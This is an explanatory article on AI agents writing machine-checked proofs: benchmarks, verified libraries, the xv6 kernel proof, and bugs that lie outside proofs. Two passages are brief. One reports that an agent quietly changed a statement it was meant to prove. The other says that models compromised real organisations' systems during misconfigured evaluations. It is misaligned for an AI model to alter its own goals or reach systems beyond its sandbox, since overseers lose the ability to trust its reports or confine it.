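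In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a later essay about the same work, Paraskevopoulou reports that agents have since extended the proof to programs that run forever, though "not without frustration". Over a weekend, an agent also turned 45 pages of handwritten proof about a language for specifying smart contracts into 4,400 lines of machine-checked proof, and found a small error in the original. In a larger project, Microsoft researchers used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures within weeks, with over 100,000 lines of proof. In most of these cases, someone already knew how the argument should go. Paraskevopoulou says her own success depended on the existing template and an expert who understood it, and she leaves open how well agents would do without them.

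### What it costs to supervise an agent

Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than comparable verification by hand. ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together required about 16 hours of his time and €150 in fees for the language models. The ratio itself comes from FrodoKEM alone. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable program and proof, while the agent's version took about six hours of supervision:

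240 ÷ 6 = 40.

Including the time spent on reviewing and on building the instruction file brings the ratio down to about 20.

The comparison covers one program and one junior developer, and Philipp calls it illustrative. It also concerns the weaker kind of proof. FrodoKEM, the program in which the agent packed the wrong number of bits, has no proof of functional correctness. So the figure gives little idea of what an agent would save on a proof of functional correctness like seL4's.

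Paraskevopoulou's experience suggests the same conclusion but isn't a second measurement, because she checked on the agent between other tasks and kept no log of her hours. Four days is much less than several months, but the experts who wrote the earlier proof also had to invent the method that the agent reused.

An earlier trial went less well. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) describes how a researcher at Galois, a formal-methods company, used Claude Code to translate a paper on concurrent programs into Lean. The agent sometimes completed a large task on the first attempt and could correct most of the mistakes Lean reported. It had produced about 2,500 lines by the halfway point of the plan, but the researcher, who had co-written the original paper, thought doing the work by hand would probably have been quicker.

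The delay came mainly from rare misunderstandings that did not cause an error in Lean. The agent recorded them in comments, later reread the comments and built on them, and the researcher had to correct the resulting work. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and both Philipp and Paraskevopoulou used newer models. But a proof checker can't detect a wrong definition that causes no error, so this part of the supervision still needs someone who knows the subject. Making proofs easier to produce may increase this work, because there will be many more definitions and contracts to read.

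### How often agents succeed on realistic tasks

Philipp and Paraskevopoulou chose their own projects, so their successes are weak evidence of how often an agent would fail on somebody else's. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of tasks instead. It starts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a problem description and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Most fixes are small, and the median official fix adds four lines and removes two.

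With the help of AI agents, Ma and colleagues wrote a formal specification for every task and proved that a version of the official fix met it. One task concerns a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library, that cut off parts of some histograms. The specification requires the box around the plot to contain every point, and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, an enormous box would be acceptable. The team also confirmed that the original code for each task violated its specification. To keep the proofs manageable, they made assumptions about how the existing functions called by a fix behave, which they first tested on many inputs.

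They then gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. The ranges in this table cover three different verification tools.

| What the agent had | Tasks where its fix passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The problem and the code | 85.0% |
| A verification tool as well, with a specification that the agent wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| A verification tool and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The agent did not benefit from verifying its code against its own specifications, because these often left out part of the required behaviour. A correct specification helped a lot, and the agent could usually prove that its code met that specification. When Ma and colleagues counted only fixes that passed the tests and came with such a proof, the score was still 93.6–95.0%.

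Some of the improvement came from the specification revealing which functions needed changing. Telling the agent only which functions to change raised its score to 88.2% in the main comparison and to 91–93% in repeated runs. The rest of the specification therefore added roughly four to seven percentage points.

Passing the tests was also weak evidence that a fix was correct. An AI auditor searched for inputs on which the unaided agent's fixes behaved differently from the official ones, and only 58.2% of the tasks had fixes that passed both the hidden tests and this audit. Nearly a third of the fixes that had passed every hidden test were therefore probably wrong on some inputs.

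Ma and colleagues argue that only a formal specification closes this gap. When they gave the agent a structured specification in ordinary English, 97.8% of its fixes passed the tests, more than with any formal specification, but only 80.0% passed the audit. However, the fixes made with formal specifications faced a different check. They had to satisfy the specification, and no auditor searched for other differences from the official fix, so a faulty fix could still pass if the specification omitted something. The results support giving agents correct specifications, but they don't show how much of the benefit depends on writing them formally.

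The proofs also apply to a translation of each fix into the verification tool's own language. AI judges decide whether the Python code does the same thing, so a mistake in the translation could mean that the translated program is proved correct while the Python fix is faulty. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their overall guarantee "is not a proof". They also tried their method on 266 larger tasks and built verified versions of 242. For 22 of the other 24, the official fix made no change that this kind of specification could express. Most of these fixes only renamed or moved code.

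*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower skill of finding a proof once the code and specification are fixed. Its 280 tasks are proof obligations in Rocq, 200 from C programs in a software verification competition and 80 from Linux kernel code, including functions that copy memory and text. The agent, also called ProofCoder, could not change the statement it had to prove.

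One proof obligation, about a loop that works through an array, shows how ProofCoder uses Rocq's feedback. Given that every entry before position *i* is a valid 32-bit number, and that the entry at *i* is too, the agent had to prove that the entry at any position *j* ≤ *i* is valid. It first applied the fact about earlier entries to *j*, but Rocq's feedback showed that this required *j* < *i*, which does not follow from *j* ≤ *i*. The agent kept the beginning of its proof, split the rest into the cases *j* < *i* and *j* = *i*, and proved both. An earlier system, AutoRocq, found the same two cases but used up its budget without proving the second.

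Using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, ProofCoder proved 168 of the 280 obligations (60%), and AutoRocq proved 132 (47%). ProofCoder cost an average of 8 cents per obligation for the competition programs and 18 cents for the Linux code, about half as much as AutoRocq. When Afonso and colleagues made ProofCoder start again after every error instead of letting it repair part of the proof, it proved only 105 obligations.

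Nobody knows how many of these obligations are provable, so ProofCoder's success rate on the provable ones may be higher than 60%. Afonso and colleagues also chose the 200 longest obligations from the competition programs, which probably made the test harder. But a single unproved obligation leaves a program unverified, and a system the size of Linux would have an enormous number of obligations to prove.

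Philipp's agents proved every obligation partly because they could rewrite the code, choose a different way to store the data, or change the contract when a proof failed. ProofCoder had less freedom because it had to prove statements about code that other people had written without proofs in mind. This suggests that agents will find it easier to build new verified software than to verify the old software that most computers run.

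## Proofs about compiled programs, from 123 open-source libraries to an operating-system kernel

In the autumn of 2026, two projects proved properties of compiled programs, the machine instructions that a processor runs, rather than of their source code. In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. A month earlier, two MIT researchers had published a proof about xv6, a small operating-system kernel for teaching. People had written all of this software without proofs in mind.

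### From a fuzz test to a statement about every input

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each has one or more fuzz tests, which are short programs that connect the library to a fuzzer. A fuzz test for a library that reads XML, a common format for structured documents, might work like this:

1. Create an XML parser.
2. Give the parser the bytes that the fuzzer has generated.
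3. Release the parser's memory and exit.

The test doesn't include the correct result of parsing anything, but whoever wrote it clearly expected the parser to cope with any input. Claude's first job was to turn expectations like this into specifications. For the XML test, the specification would be:

for every string of bytes *d* shorter than 64 MB, program(*d*) exits normally.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. An assertion is a check that stops the program if a condition that should always hold is false. Memory-safety errors are listed separately from crashes because a program that reads a few bytes too far often keeps running. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

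A proof can cover every possible input without checking each one. Suppose a parser reads its input in a loop, with *i* as the current position. The proof needs the invariant that *i* is at least 0 and less than the length of the input whenever the program reads a byte. This holds for every input because *i* starts at 0 and increases by 1 each time, and the loop stops when *i* reaches the length. In machine code, *i* is a number in one of the processor's registers, and the proof has to show that the start address plus *i* lies inside the block of memory that holds the input.

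Claude proved such statements for 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests call into the libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, gives their total length. The average is about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the original seL4 proof. Machine code takes many small steps to do what one line of C does, so length is a poor measure of how hard the proofs were.

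### Why the compiler no longer has to be trusted

The original seL4 proof was about C code, so it applied to the running kernel only if the compiler had translated the C correctly. Compilers have bugs, and even a correct one can do things a programmer doesn't expect. For example, a programmer might check for overflow by testing whether *x* + 100 < *x*. The C standard doesn't define what happens when a signed number overflows, so the compiler may assume it never does and delete the test. A proof about the source code that relied on the test would then not apply to the running program.

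A proof about a compiled program starts from the instructions the compiler produced. If the compiler deleted a necessary check or mistranslated a line, and the resulting program can crash, no valid proof can show that it won't. The trusted computing base therefore doesn't include the compiler. This would hold even for a compiler corrupted by Thompson's attack, but only for the property in the theorem. A program with a back door could still satisfy a no-crash theorem, because a back door can let an attacker in without crashing anything.

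CompCert, the verified C compiler, removes the same item from the list with a proof that covers every program it compiles, but developers have to use CompCert. A proof about a compiled program works with any compiler but applies to only one compiled file, so a new proof is needed if a new compiler version or a different optimisation setting produces different instructions.

Anthropic and Theorem compiled the libraries for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, so the 239 proofs don't cover the versions that run on most laptops and phones, which have x86 or Arm processors. The RISC-V proofs are still good evidence about the source code, but to apply them to a laptop version, the user has to trust a compiler again.

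The guarantee also depends on the mathematical model of the computer, which includes RISC-V instructions, the behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. If the real Linux responds to a request in a way that the model rules out, the theorem may not apply. The programs are also single-threaded, so they carry out one sequence of instructions at a time. Many applications call a library from several threads at once, and two threads that change the same data at the same moment can cause errors that these proofs don't cover. The programs are also statically linked, so each file contains its own copy of the library code it needs. Most Linux programs load shared copies when they start, and those copies may differ from the verified one.

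### The bugs, the repairs and the cost

A failed proof can reveal a bug. Suppose a decompressor keeps count of the free space in its output buffer, and the proof must show that the program never subtracts more than that count. If some input makes it subtract 5 from 3, no proof exists. An unsigned 32-bit counter would wrap round to 4,294,967,294, and the program could then write far past the end of the buffer.

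Claude found a bug of this general kind, in which a counter that fell below zero could cause an out-of-bounds write during decompression. The news outlet RBC-Ukraine, relaying another outlet's report, puts the total number of bugs in the hundreds and lists four other examples:

- a fault in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory;
- an out-of-bounds read that depends on the order in which a program performs operations on its open files;
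- a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used XML parser;
- a logic bug that provides a way round a limit on file downloads.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. Fuzzers probably missed the one in the image decoder because they favour small inputs that run quickly. That bug is also near the theorem's limit, and the theorem would not cover a similar one that needed 65 MB.

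The download bug is more surprising, because a program can ignore a download limit without crashing. A no-crash proof can expose such a bug if the fuzz test contains an assertion about the limit. Otherwise, the agent would have to notice the bug while reading the code for another reason.

Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs. These repairs still need ordinary tests, because a decoder that rejected every image would never crash and would be easy to prove safe. The new proofs apply to the repaired versions, so users benefit only after the maintainers accept the changes and users install them.

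Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. That is very fast by the standards of seL4, but the proofs about the libraries are closer to the weaker kind that Philipp's agents produced than to a proof of functional correctness. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for some targets it could not prove, so the 239 entry points are the successes from a larger set. It expects better models and reusing proofs to make verification cheaper.

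Anthropic introduces the project by arguing that standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer enough and that "we need ways to prove that code is free of bugs". The theorems prove much less than the absence of bugs. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic itself stresses that verified software can still have bugs and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof.

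### Who checked the specifications

Rocq could not check whether the specifications expressed what people wanted, but they were easier to review because they all used almost the same requirement. A reviewer who has understood the definition of a normal exit has checked the most important part of all 239 specifications. The people who wrote the fuzz tests had also already decided which parts of each library to test.

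But they wrote those tests to help a fuzzer find crashes, so the tests didn't need to be complete. A test might call the functions that read a file format but never the ones that write it. It might also return immediately when the input is larger than 1 MB, to save time. The theorem would then be true for larger inputs only because the program does nothing with them. Neither gap would make a proof fail, so somebody has to read the fuzz tests to find what they leave out.

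In an earlier project, *lf-lean*, Theorem used a tool called rocq-dove to generate the correctness specifications for 1,276 translations automatically, so nobody had to decide what "correct" meant for each one. Theorem estimates that the translations would have taken people three person-months and verifying them another 2.5 person-years. Automatic specifications suit translation because the result must always match the original. "Never crash" is also the same requirement for every program, but neither a general rule nor a typical fuzz test specifies which picture an image decoder should produce from a given file.

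Anthropic is publishing proofs for the programs that needed no changes, along with previously unreleased trusted components, and has invited others to verify the work. Outsiders can check these proofs by running Rocq, without trusting Claude or Anthropic. Judging the specifications and the model of Linux takes more effort, because people have to read them. Until outsiders do, the assurance that the specifications are right comes from Anthropic and Theorem, which both have a commercial interest in the result.

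### A theorem about a whole kernel

The library proofs assume that the operating system behaves as expected. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified an operating-system kernel in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. (Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's post.) The kernel, xv6, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. It is tiny compared with Linux, but it has a file system, runs many programs at once and uses several processor cores. Its developers, unlike those of seL4, did not design it for verification.

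The kernel theorem is about two files that the normal build process produces. One is the compiled kernel, and the other is a disk image that contains the first user programs. In ordinary language, the theorem is:

If a computer that behaves like the model starts from these two files, the kernel maintains all its invariants in every possible execution.

The possible executions include every order in which eight cores, the devices and the interrupts can act, with power failures at any moment. Kaashoek and Zeldovich draw four main conclusions from the theorem:

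- The kernel never fails an assertion, releases the same memory twice or jumps to an arbitrary address.
- No user program can corrupt the kernel's memory, and a program can enter the kernel only through the proper route.
- The file system on the disk stays consistent even if the power fails while several programs are using it.
- The kernel never uses the hardware in a way that the hardware's rules leave undefined.

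Eight cores that take only ten steps each can interleave those steps in more than 10<sup>66</sup> orders. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid checking each order by using concurrent separation logic, which divides up the computer's state. For example, a proof about one core can own that core's registers and rely on nothing else changing them. Data that several cores share belongs to an invariant, often protected by a lock. A core that holds the lock may break the invariant but must restore it before releasing the lock. A proof about one function on one core then remains valid whatever the other cores do. Their framework, MachCSL, extends this method down to the individual steps inside a processor instruction.

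Shared memory also makes the proof harder, because one core may not see another core's write immediately. The model represents this with a log of all writes. Suppose entry 40 sets a flag to 0 and entry 50 sets it to 1. A core that is only guaranteed to see entries up to 45 may read either value, so the proof has to work for both. Certain instructions force the core to see later entries. If a programmer has left out one that the kernel needs, the proof fails.

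When the kernel loads a new program, a core may still have old instructions in its cache and could run those instead of the new ones unless the kernel clears them. The original seL4 proof assumed that the kernel managed the caches correctly, but the xv6 proof has to show that the kernel clears the instruction cache.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted errors, such as a message that the command could not start. The theorem also covers several other commands and combinations of them. For instance, a file saved before a power failure must still have the right contents afterwards. If the user overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem doesn't restrict what the system prints, but the kernel's invariants still hold.

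The user can also run an unverified program in a sandbox. That program may print anything until the next restart, but it can't change files except through those already open when it started. After the restart, the system again behaves as the theorem requires. Confining an AI agent would require this kind of guarantee, because it holds for any program, including a hostile one.

### What the kernel proof still depends on

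The compiler, the linker and the tool that builds the disk image are all outside the trusted computing base, because the theorem is about the files they produced. The following must still be right:

- Rocq's proof checker;
- the description of a RISC-V core, which comes from RISC-V International, the organisation responsible for the standard, and its translation into Rocq;
- the models that Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote for shared memory, devices and power failures;
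- the real computer, which must match these models and load the correct kernel into memory every time it starts;
- the statement of the theorem, which must express something worth knowing.

The original seL4 proof, the library proofs and the xv6 proof divide the system in different places:

| | seL4 in 2009 | The 123 libraries | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the proof | C code | Compiled RISC-V programs | Compiled kernel and disk image |
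| Compiler | Trusted | Not trusted | Not trusted |
| Operating system | The C code is proved; start-up and assembly code are trusted | Trusted model of Linux | Proved, including start-up and assembly code |
| Hardware | Trusted | Trusted, through a model | Trusted, through a model |
| Proof checker | Isabelle | Rocq | Rocq |

Detailed models can also contain mistakes. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel. It also found one in the official description of the RISC-V core, which is part of the trusted computing base, and another in the tool that translates this description into Lean. If the mistake in the description had gone unnoticed, the theorem could have held for the model but not for real processors.

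The theorem also doesn't apply to xv6 on some processors that the RISC-V standard permits. Its memory model lets a core read old values, but these processors reorder memory operations more freely than the model allows.

The theorem also leaves out two properties that users would want. It limits what the system may do but doesn't require it to do anything, so a kernel that froze as soon as it started would satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it produces output. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program learning another's data, which matters more for security. A hostile program in the sandbox could not damage the kernel, but it might still obtain an encryption key from a program running beside it.

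After completing the proof in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved the whole development to Lean. Checking it in both systems reduces the risk from a fault in Rocq.

### How much of the kernel proof AI wrote

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code extensively to write the proofs and the intermediate specifications, which describe individual kernel functions and connect the hardware model to the final theorem. But they came up with MachCSL themselves, gave the agents a detailed plan and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their prompts contained about three times as much text as the paper.

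The finished proof has about 1.6 million lines, and the project took 102 days, including the time to develop MachCSL. That is nearly 16,000 lines a day, far more than two people could write by hand, so the agents probably wrote most of the text. But they might not have been able to verify the kernel alone, because the experts had to work out a new method and explain it to them. Paraskevopoulou's agent had an existing proof to adapt.

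The researchers did not need to inspect the proofs, and a mistake in an intermediate specification would not undermine the final theorem. If an agent made a specification too weak, the proofs that depended on it would fail, which is how Paraskevopoulou's agent revealed that it had changed a statement. An agent also could not prove that the code met a specification that was too strong. To check the guarantee itself, people need to review only the final theorem and the models it refers to.

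If both researchers had worked on all 102 days, the xv6 proof would have taken 204 person-days, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. The xv6 proof is much longer relative to its code, with about 240 lines of proof per line of source code compared with seL4's 23, but agents make length less of an obstacle. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ and the seL4 team had fewer existing tools to build on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also experts in operating systems and verification, so their 102 days are a poor guide to how long another team would need.

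## Failures outside the proof: runtime, configuration and hardware

The lean-zip library, a Lean version of zlib, was de Moura's main evidence that proofs can be produced with little effort, but it soon became a test of how much a proof leaves out. Its main theorem is that decompression undoes compression. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes Claude's attempt to break the library in April 2026. Claude found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code, but it did find a way to crash the program and a serious fault in Lean's runtime.

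### 105 million attempts to break lean-zip

Before giving Claude the code, Gopinathan deleted the theorems, specifications and documentation, because an agent that could see the code was verified might have stopped early. Gopinathan also removed lean-zip's links to the original C version of zlib, so that Claude would test only the Lean version.

Claude ran 16 fuzzers at once for about 19 hours. They covered compression and five kinds of unpacking, including ZIP and gzip files. For some runs, Claude compiled the program with AddressSanitizer and a similar tool, which report when a program touches memory it shouldn't or does something the C language leaves undefined. Claude also wrote 48 attack files based on past vulnerabilities in zlib.

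The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times, or about 1,500 times a second. Four inputs crashed it, and Claude traced one memory vulnerability to the runtime.

This is good evidence that lean-zip's own code handles memory safely, but weaker evidence for the value of the theorem. Lean either requires a proof that an array index is valid or checks the index at runtime, so an unverified Lean program should have few memory errors too. The theorem is about whether the program returns the right data, which the memory tools don't check. Fuzzing an unverified Lean version of zlib would help show how much the proofs added, but Gopinathan reports no such comparison.

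### How one missing check exposed two faults

A ZIP file contains a directory that lists the size of each file packed inside it. The archive parser in lean-zip, which reads this directory, called Lean to read the listed number of bytes without checking that the ZIP file was long enough. Claude made a 156-byte ZIP file with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The program tried to reserve more memory than the computer had, and crashed. An attacker could use such a file for a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the real one.

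Nobody had proved anything about the archive parser. The main theorem covers compressing and decompressing a piece of data, not unpacking an archive.

A larger number in the same field causes a worse problem. When a program asks for an array of *n* bytes, Lean's runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records:

memory reserved = 24 + *n*.

The computer stores this sum as a 64-bit number, which wraps round to zero at 2<sup>64</sup>. The largest size that a ZIP file can claim is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, and

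24 + (2<sup>64</sup> − 1) = 2<sup>64</sup> + 23,

which wraps round to 23. The runtime therefore reserves about 23 bytes, too few even for its own records, and then copies in as much data as the file can supply. The data overwrites whatever comes next in memory. This is a heap buffer overflow, named after the heap, the area from which a running program obtains memory. Attackers often use such overflows to take control of a program, though Gopinathan demonstrated only the overflow itself.

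By this formula, only the 24 largest values of *n* cause the overflow. A tool that chose sizes at random would almost never try one, but fuzzers and experienced attackers deliberately try extreme values.

The overflow also affects Lean programs that don't use ZIP files. Gopinathan triggers it with a five-line program that writes "hello" to a file and then tries to read 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes from it. When Gopinathan wrote about the bug, it was in every version of Lean 4 to date and a fix was pending. A runtime function that fetches random bytes contained the same mistake.

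Neither fault contradicts the theorem. In Lean's logic, a byte array is a list of bytes, and creating one always succeeds. The theorem doesn't cover how the runtime allocates memory for it.

### Whether the faults count against verification

Programmers who discussed Gopinathan's findings online disagreed about whether the title was misleading. Some thought it was, because the theorem is still true, Lean's kernel was not at fault, and repairing the runtime would not change the proof. Others answered that people run the whole program, including the runtime. A user who loses money to a buffer overflow won't care which part contained it, especially if the seller had promised verified software.

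Gopinathan accepts that the proofs covered neither fault, and considers the clean result for the Lean code the more remarkable finding. The critics of the title are right that the theorem still holds. But those who argue for replacing trust in human code conclude that people can rely on proved code without reading it. Someone who relied on lean-zip this way to unpack files from strangers would have been exposed to both faults.

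The sum of failure chances used an invented figure of 0% for faults in proven code, which is right only if the proof covers all the code. A program like lean-zip therefore still needs an entry for its unverified parts. The sum already had an entry for the runtime, though an overflow there affects many programs at once.

Proving a fairly modest theorem, that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains, would have blocked the malicious ZIP files. It would also have protected lean-zip from the runtime fault, at least when the attack came through an archive. Other Lean programs would still have needed a fix to the runtime, which Lean's proofs don't cover because it is written in C++.

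### Bugs at the edges of earlier verified systems

A similar pattern appeared years before AI agents could write proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months reviewing and testing the code of three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several computers. They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, even though the team looked specifically for protocol bugs.

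Eleven of the bugs involved the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the proved part of a system to the network, the disk and the operating system. Verdi, for example, regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but its shim layer erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the program used UDP, a network protocol that can lose or repeat messages. An old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one.

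One of Verdi's crashes closely resembles the problem with Lean. A function generated from verified code built a list by calling itself once for each entry, and each call used some memory. When one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the calls used up the available memory and the server crashed. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

Three bugs were in the verification tools, though not in the part that reasons about proofs. When the automatic solver crashed, IronFleet's build tool misinterpreted the resulting messages and reported that the program had passed. The solver supplied with IronFleet could not start because it came with incompatible libraries. Together, these mistakes could make any program appear verified, including one that asserted something false.

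The remaining two bugs were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that a server would carry out a repeated request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. A bank using such a server could make the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include this requirement, and that the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to clarify this.

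Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, because these systems are much larger and have far more users. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive, and they explain it convincingly. A mistake in a verified component's code can break a proved property only if a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it, whereas a mistake in the shim layer can break one by itself.

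This also suggests testing the shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code. A set of tests aimed at these parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of the tests deliberately break the program and check that verification then fails. If the program still passes, as it did after the seven-line change to IronFleet, the specification probably leaves something out.

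### Cryptographic proofs that nobody ran

Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptography, maintains the libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. The messaging app Signal uses code from both. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities in them, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. (Kobeissi and his company, Symbolic Software, call Cryspen "CE Labs".)

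One of the nine also involves a number that wraps round. Encryption methods such as AES-GCM need a different number, called a nonce, for each message sent with the same key. hpke-rs used a 32-bit counter to produce the nonces. In the version that users run, the counter silently returned to zero after 2<sup>32</sup> messages, or about 4.3 billion, and the nonces repeated. With AES-GCM, repeated nonces can reveal the key that protects messages against forgery. Few users would send that many messages with one key, but a proof that the counter never wraps round would have caught the mistake.

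In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replies that verified libraries still need review and testing because bugs keep appearing in their unverified parts. He gives the example of HACL*, an older library he helped develop, which has 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified C. Over nine years, developers twice found mistakes in its specifications, but users more often reported bugs in the small unverified part. Bhargavan also admits to introducing a bug in libcrux, in code that his test machines never ran.

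He added that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that he would be interested to hear of one. In response, Symbolic Software published *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which reports three mistakes in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, the key-exchange method that Philipp's agents also implemented.

The clearest one concerns rounding. ML-KEM compresses some numbers to *d* bits and later expands them. To expand a number *x*, it calculates

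(3329*x* + 2<sup>*d*−1</sup>) ÷ 2<sup>*d*</sup>

and drops the remainder. Adding half the divisor first makes the result round to the nearest whole number. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is correct for the compression step, where the divisor is 3,329. For *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the specification gives 832 when the right answer is 0.

The program that users ran was correct, so the mistake did them no direct harm. But the code and the specification gave different results, which should have made a proof fail. The mistake went undetected because Cryspen's build settings made the verifier accept the relevant file without checking its proofs. Cryspen's documentation still listed the file as fully verified.

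The settings also hid a false statement that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single bit. The statement was in one of the files that the default settings skipped because they took a long time to verify. Symbolic Software searched the project and found no automated process that turned the full checks on. Bhargavan writes that every change must pass verification before Cryspen accepts it. Both accounts could be accurate if these routine checks used the default settings, but then a change could pass without the skipped files being verified.

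Neither company is neutral, since Cryspen's reputation depends on verification and Symbolic Software later released a competitor to hpke-rs. But the evidence about the specifications is detailed enough for outsiders to check, and anyone can confirm the 832 by hand.

This table shows where the three investigations found faults.

| Software | Code or runtime around the proof | Specifications and proofs | Verification tools | Proved code that broke its theorem |
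|---|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column support the case for verification, though they partly reflect where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues, for example, excluded bugs in the operating system and the hardware. The Cryspen case also shows that users need to know whether anyone has run the proof. They can run it themselves with every check turned on, which is much easier than reading it.

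### Settings that cancel each other

Correct code can also be insecure because of how people configure it. *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for code unnecessarily exposed to attackers. Rohlf argues that fixing one vulnerability gives no information about those that remain, whereas closing off unneeded code makes every unknown vulnerability in it harder to reach.

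Claude examined 25 open-source projects with more than five million lines of code. It listed over 17,000 settings, 3,842 of which affected security, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. If the security settings were spread evenly, each project would have about 150, with nearly 12,000 possible pairs. People are unlikely to test every pair, let alone every larger combination.

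Claude found 162 combinations of settings that together affected security in ways the documentation did not explain, and the programs accepted all of them without a warning. Of these, 94 turned off a security control (Help Net Security, *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*, 2026).

Four unrelated projects had the same problem with rules that block computers by name. Suppose an administrator blocks "bad.example". When that computer connects, the server receives only a numerical address, such as 192.0.2.7, and has to look up the name. If another setting turns lookups off, the server compares "bad.example" with "192.0.2.7", finds no match and lets the computer in, even though each setting works as documented.

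In another project, an administrator could require every client to prove its identity with a certificate. A second setting, intended only to delay this check, removed it, so the server accepted any client. The two settings had conflicted for 21 years.

Formal verification could prevent faults like this if someone wrote a suitable specification. For the certificate setting, it might be:

if the administrator requires certificates, the server never accepts a client without one, whatever the other settings are.

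A proof of this would cover every combination at once. But the documentation did not specify what should happen for the 162 combinations, so a verifier would have had nothing to prove until somebody decided on the correct behavior. Even without a proof, refusing to start a program with conflicting settings would help.

Claude also found code that was unintentionally reachable before authentication in all 11 projects meant only for authenticated users. Anthropic said these findings were not immediately exploitable on their own. However, a bug in such code would be exposed to anyone who could connect.

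The main example was OpenSSH, which contained about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. An administrator could exclude the method, but OpenSSH still processed a key of that type before checking whether the settings allowed it. Version 10.5 moved the check earlier. Claude then found that a client could still reach signature code before the relevant checks, either by misstating the type of its key or by using a certificate. Version 10.6 put checks inside the code that reads keys and certificates, which reduced the amount of OpenSSH code reachable before login by about a fifth in a default build.

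The incomplete first repair shows how easily people can misjudge which code a stranger can reach, even when they are looking directly at the problem. A proof could establish that no excluded key ever reaches the experimental code, or that this code has no run-time errors, which would make it less dangerous to expose. Philipp's agents produced proofs of the second kind for their SSH program. Limiting access often takes less work than proving the absence of run-time errors, and it also offers some protection against bugs that such a proof doesn't cover.

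Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had compromised real organisations' systems during misconfigured security evaluations. A separate review flagged more than 10% of Anthropic's training environments for problems that included misconfiguration, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. A verified sandbox would not necessarily prevent such problems. A proof that the sandbox permits only the connections on a list remains valid when somebody adds the wrong connection to the list.

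### What a proof assumes about the processor and memory

A proof about software treats the computer as a machine that follows fixed rules. The rules usually include these:

- The processor carries out each instruction as the model describes.
- Memory keeps each value until something writes a new one.
- Programs can affect each other only in ways that the model includes.
- The computer loads the program that the proof is about.

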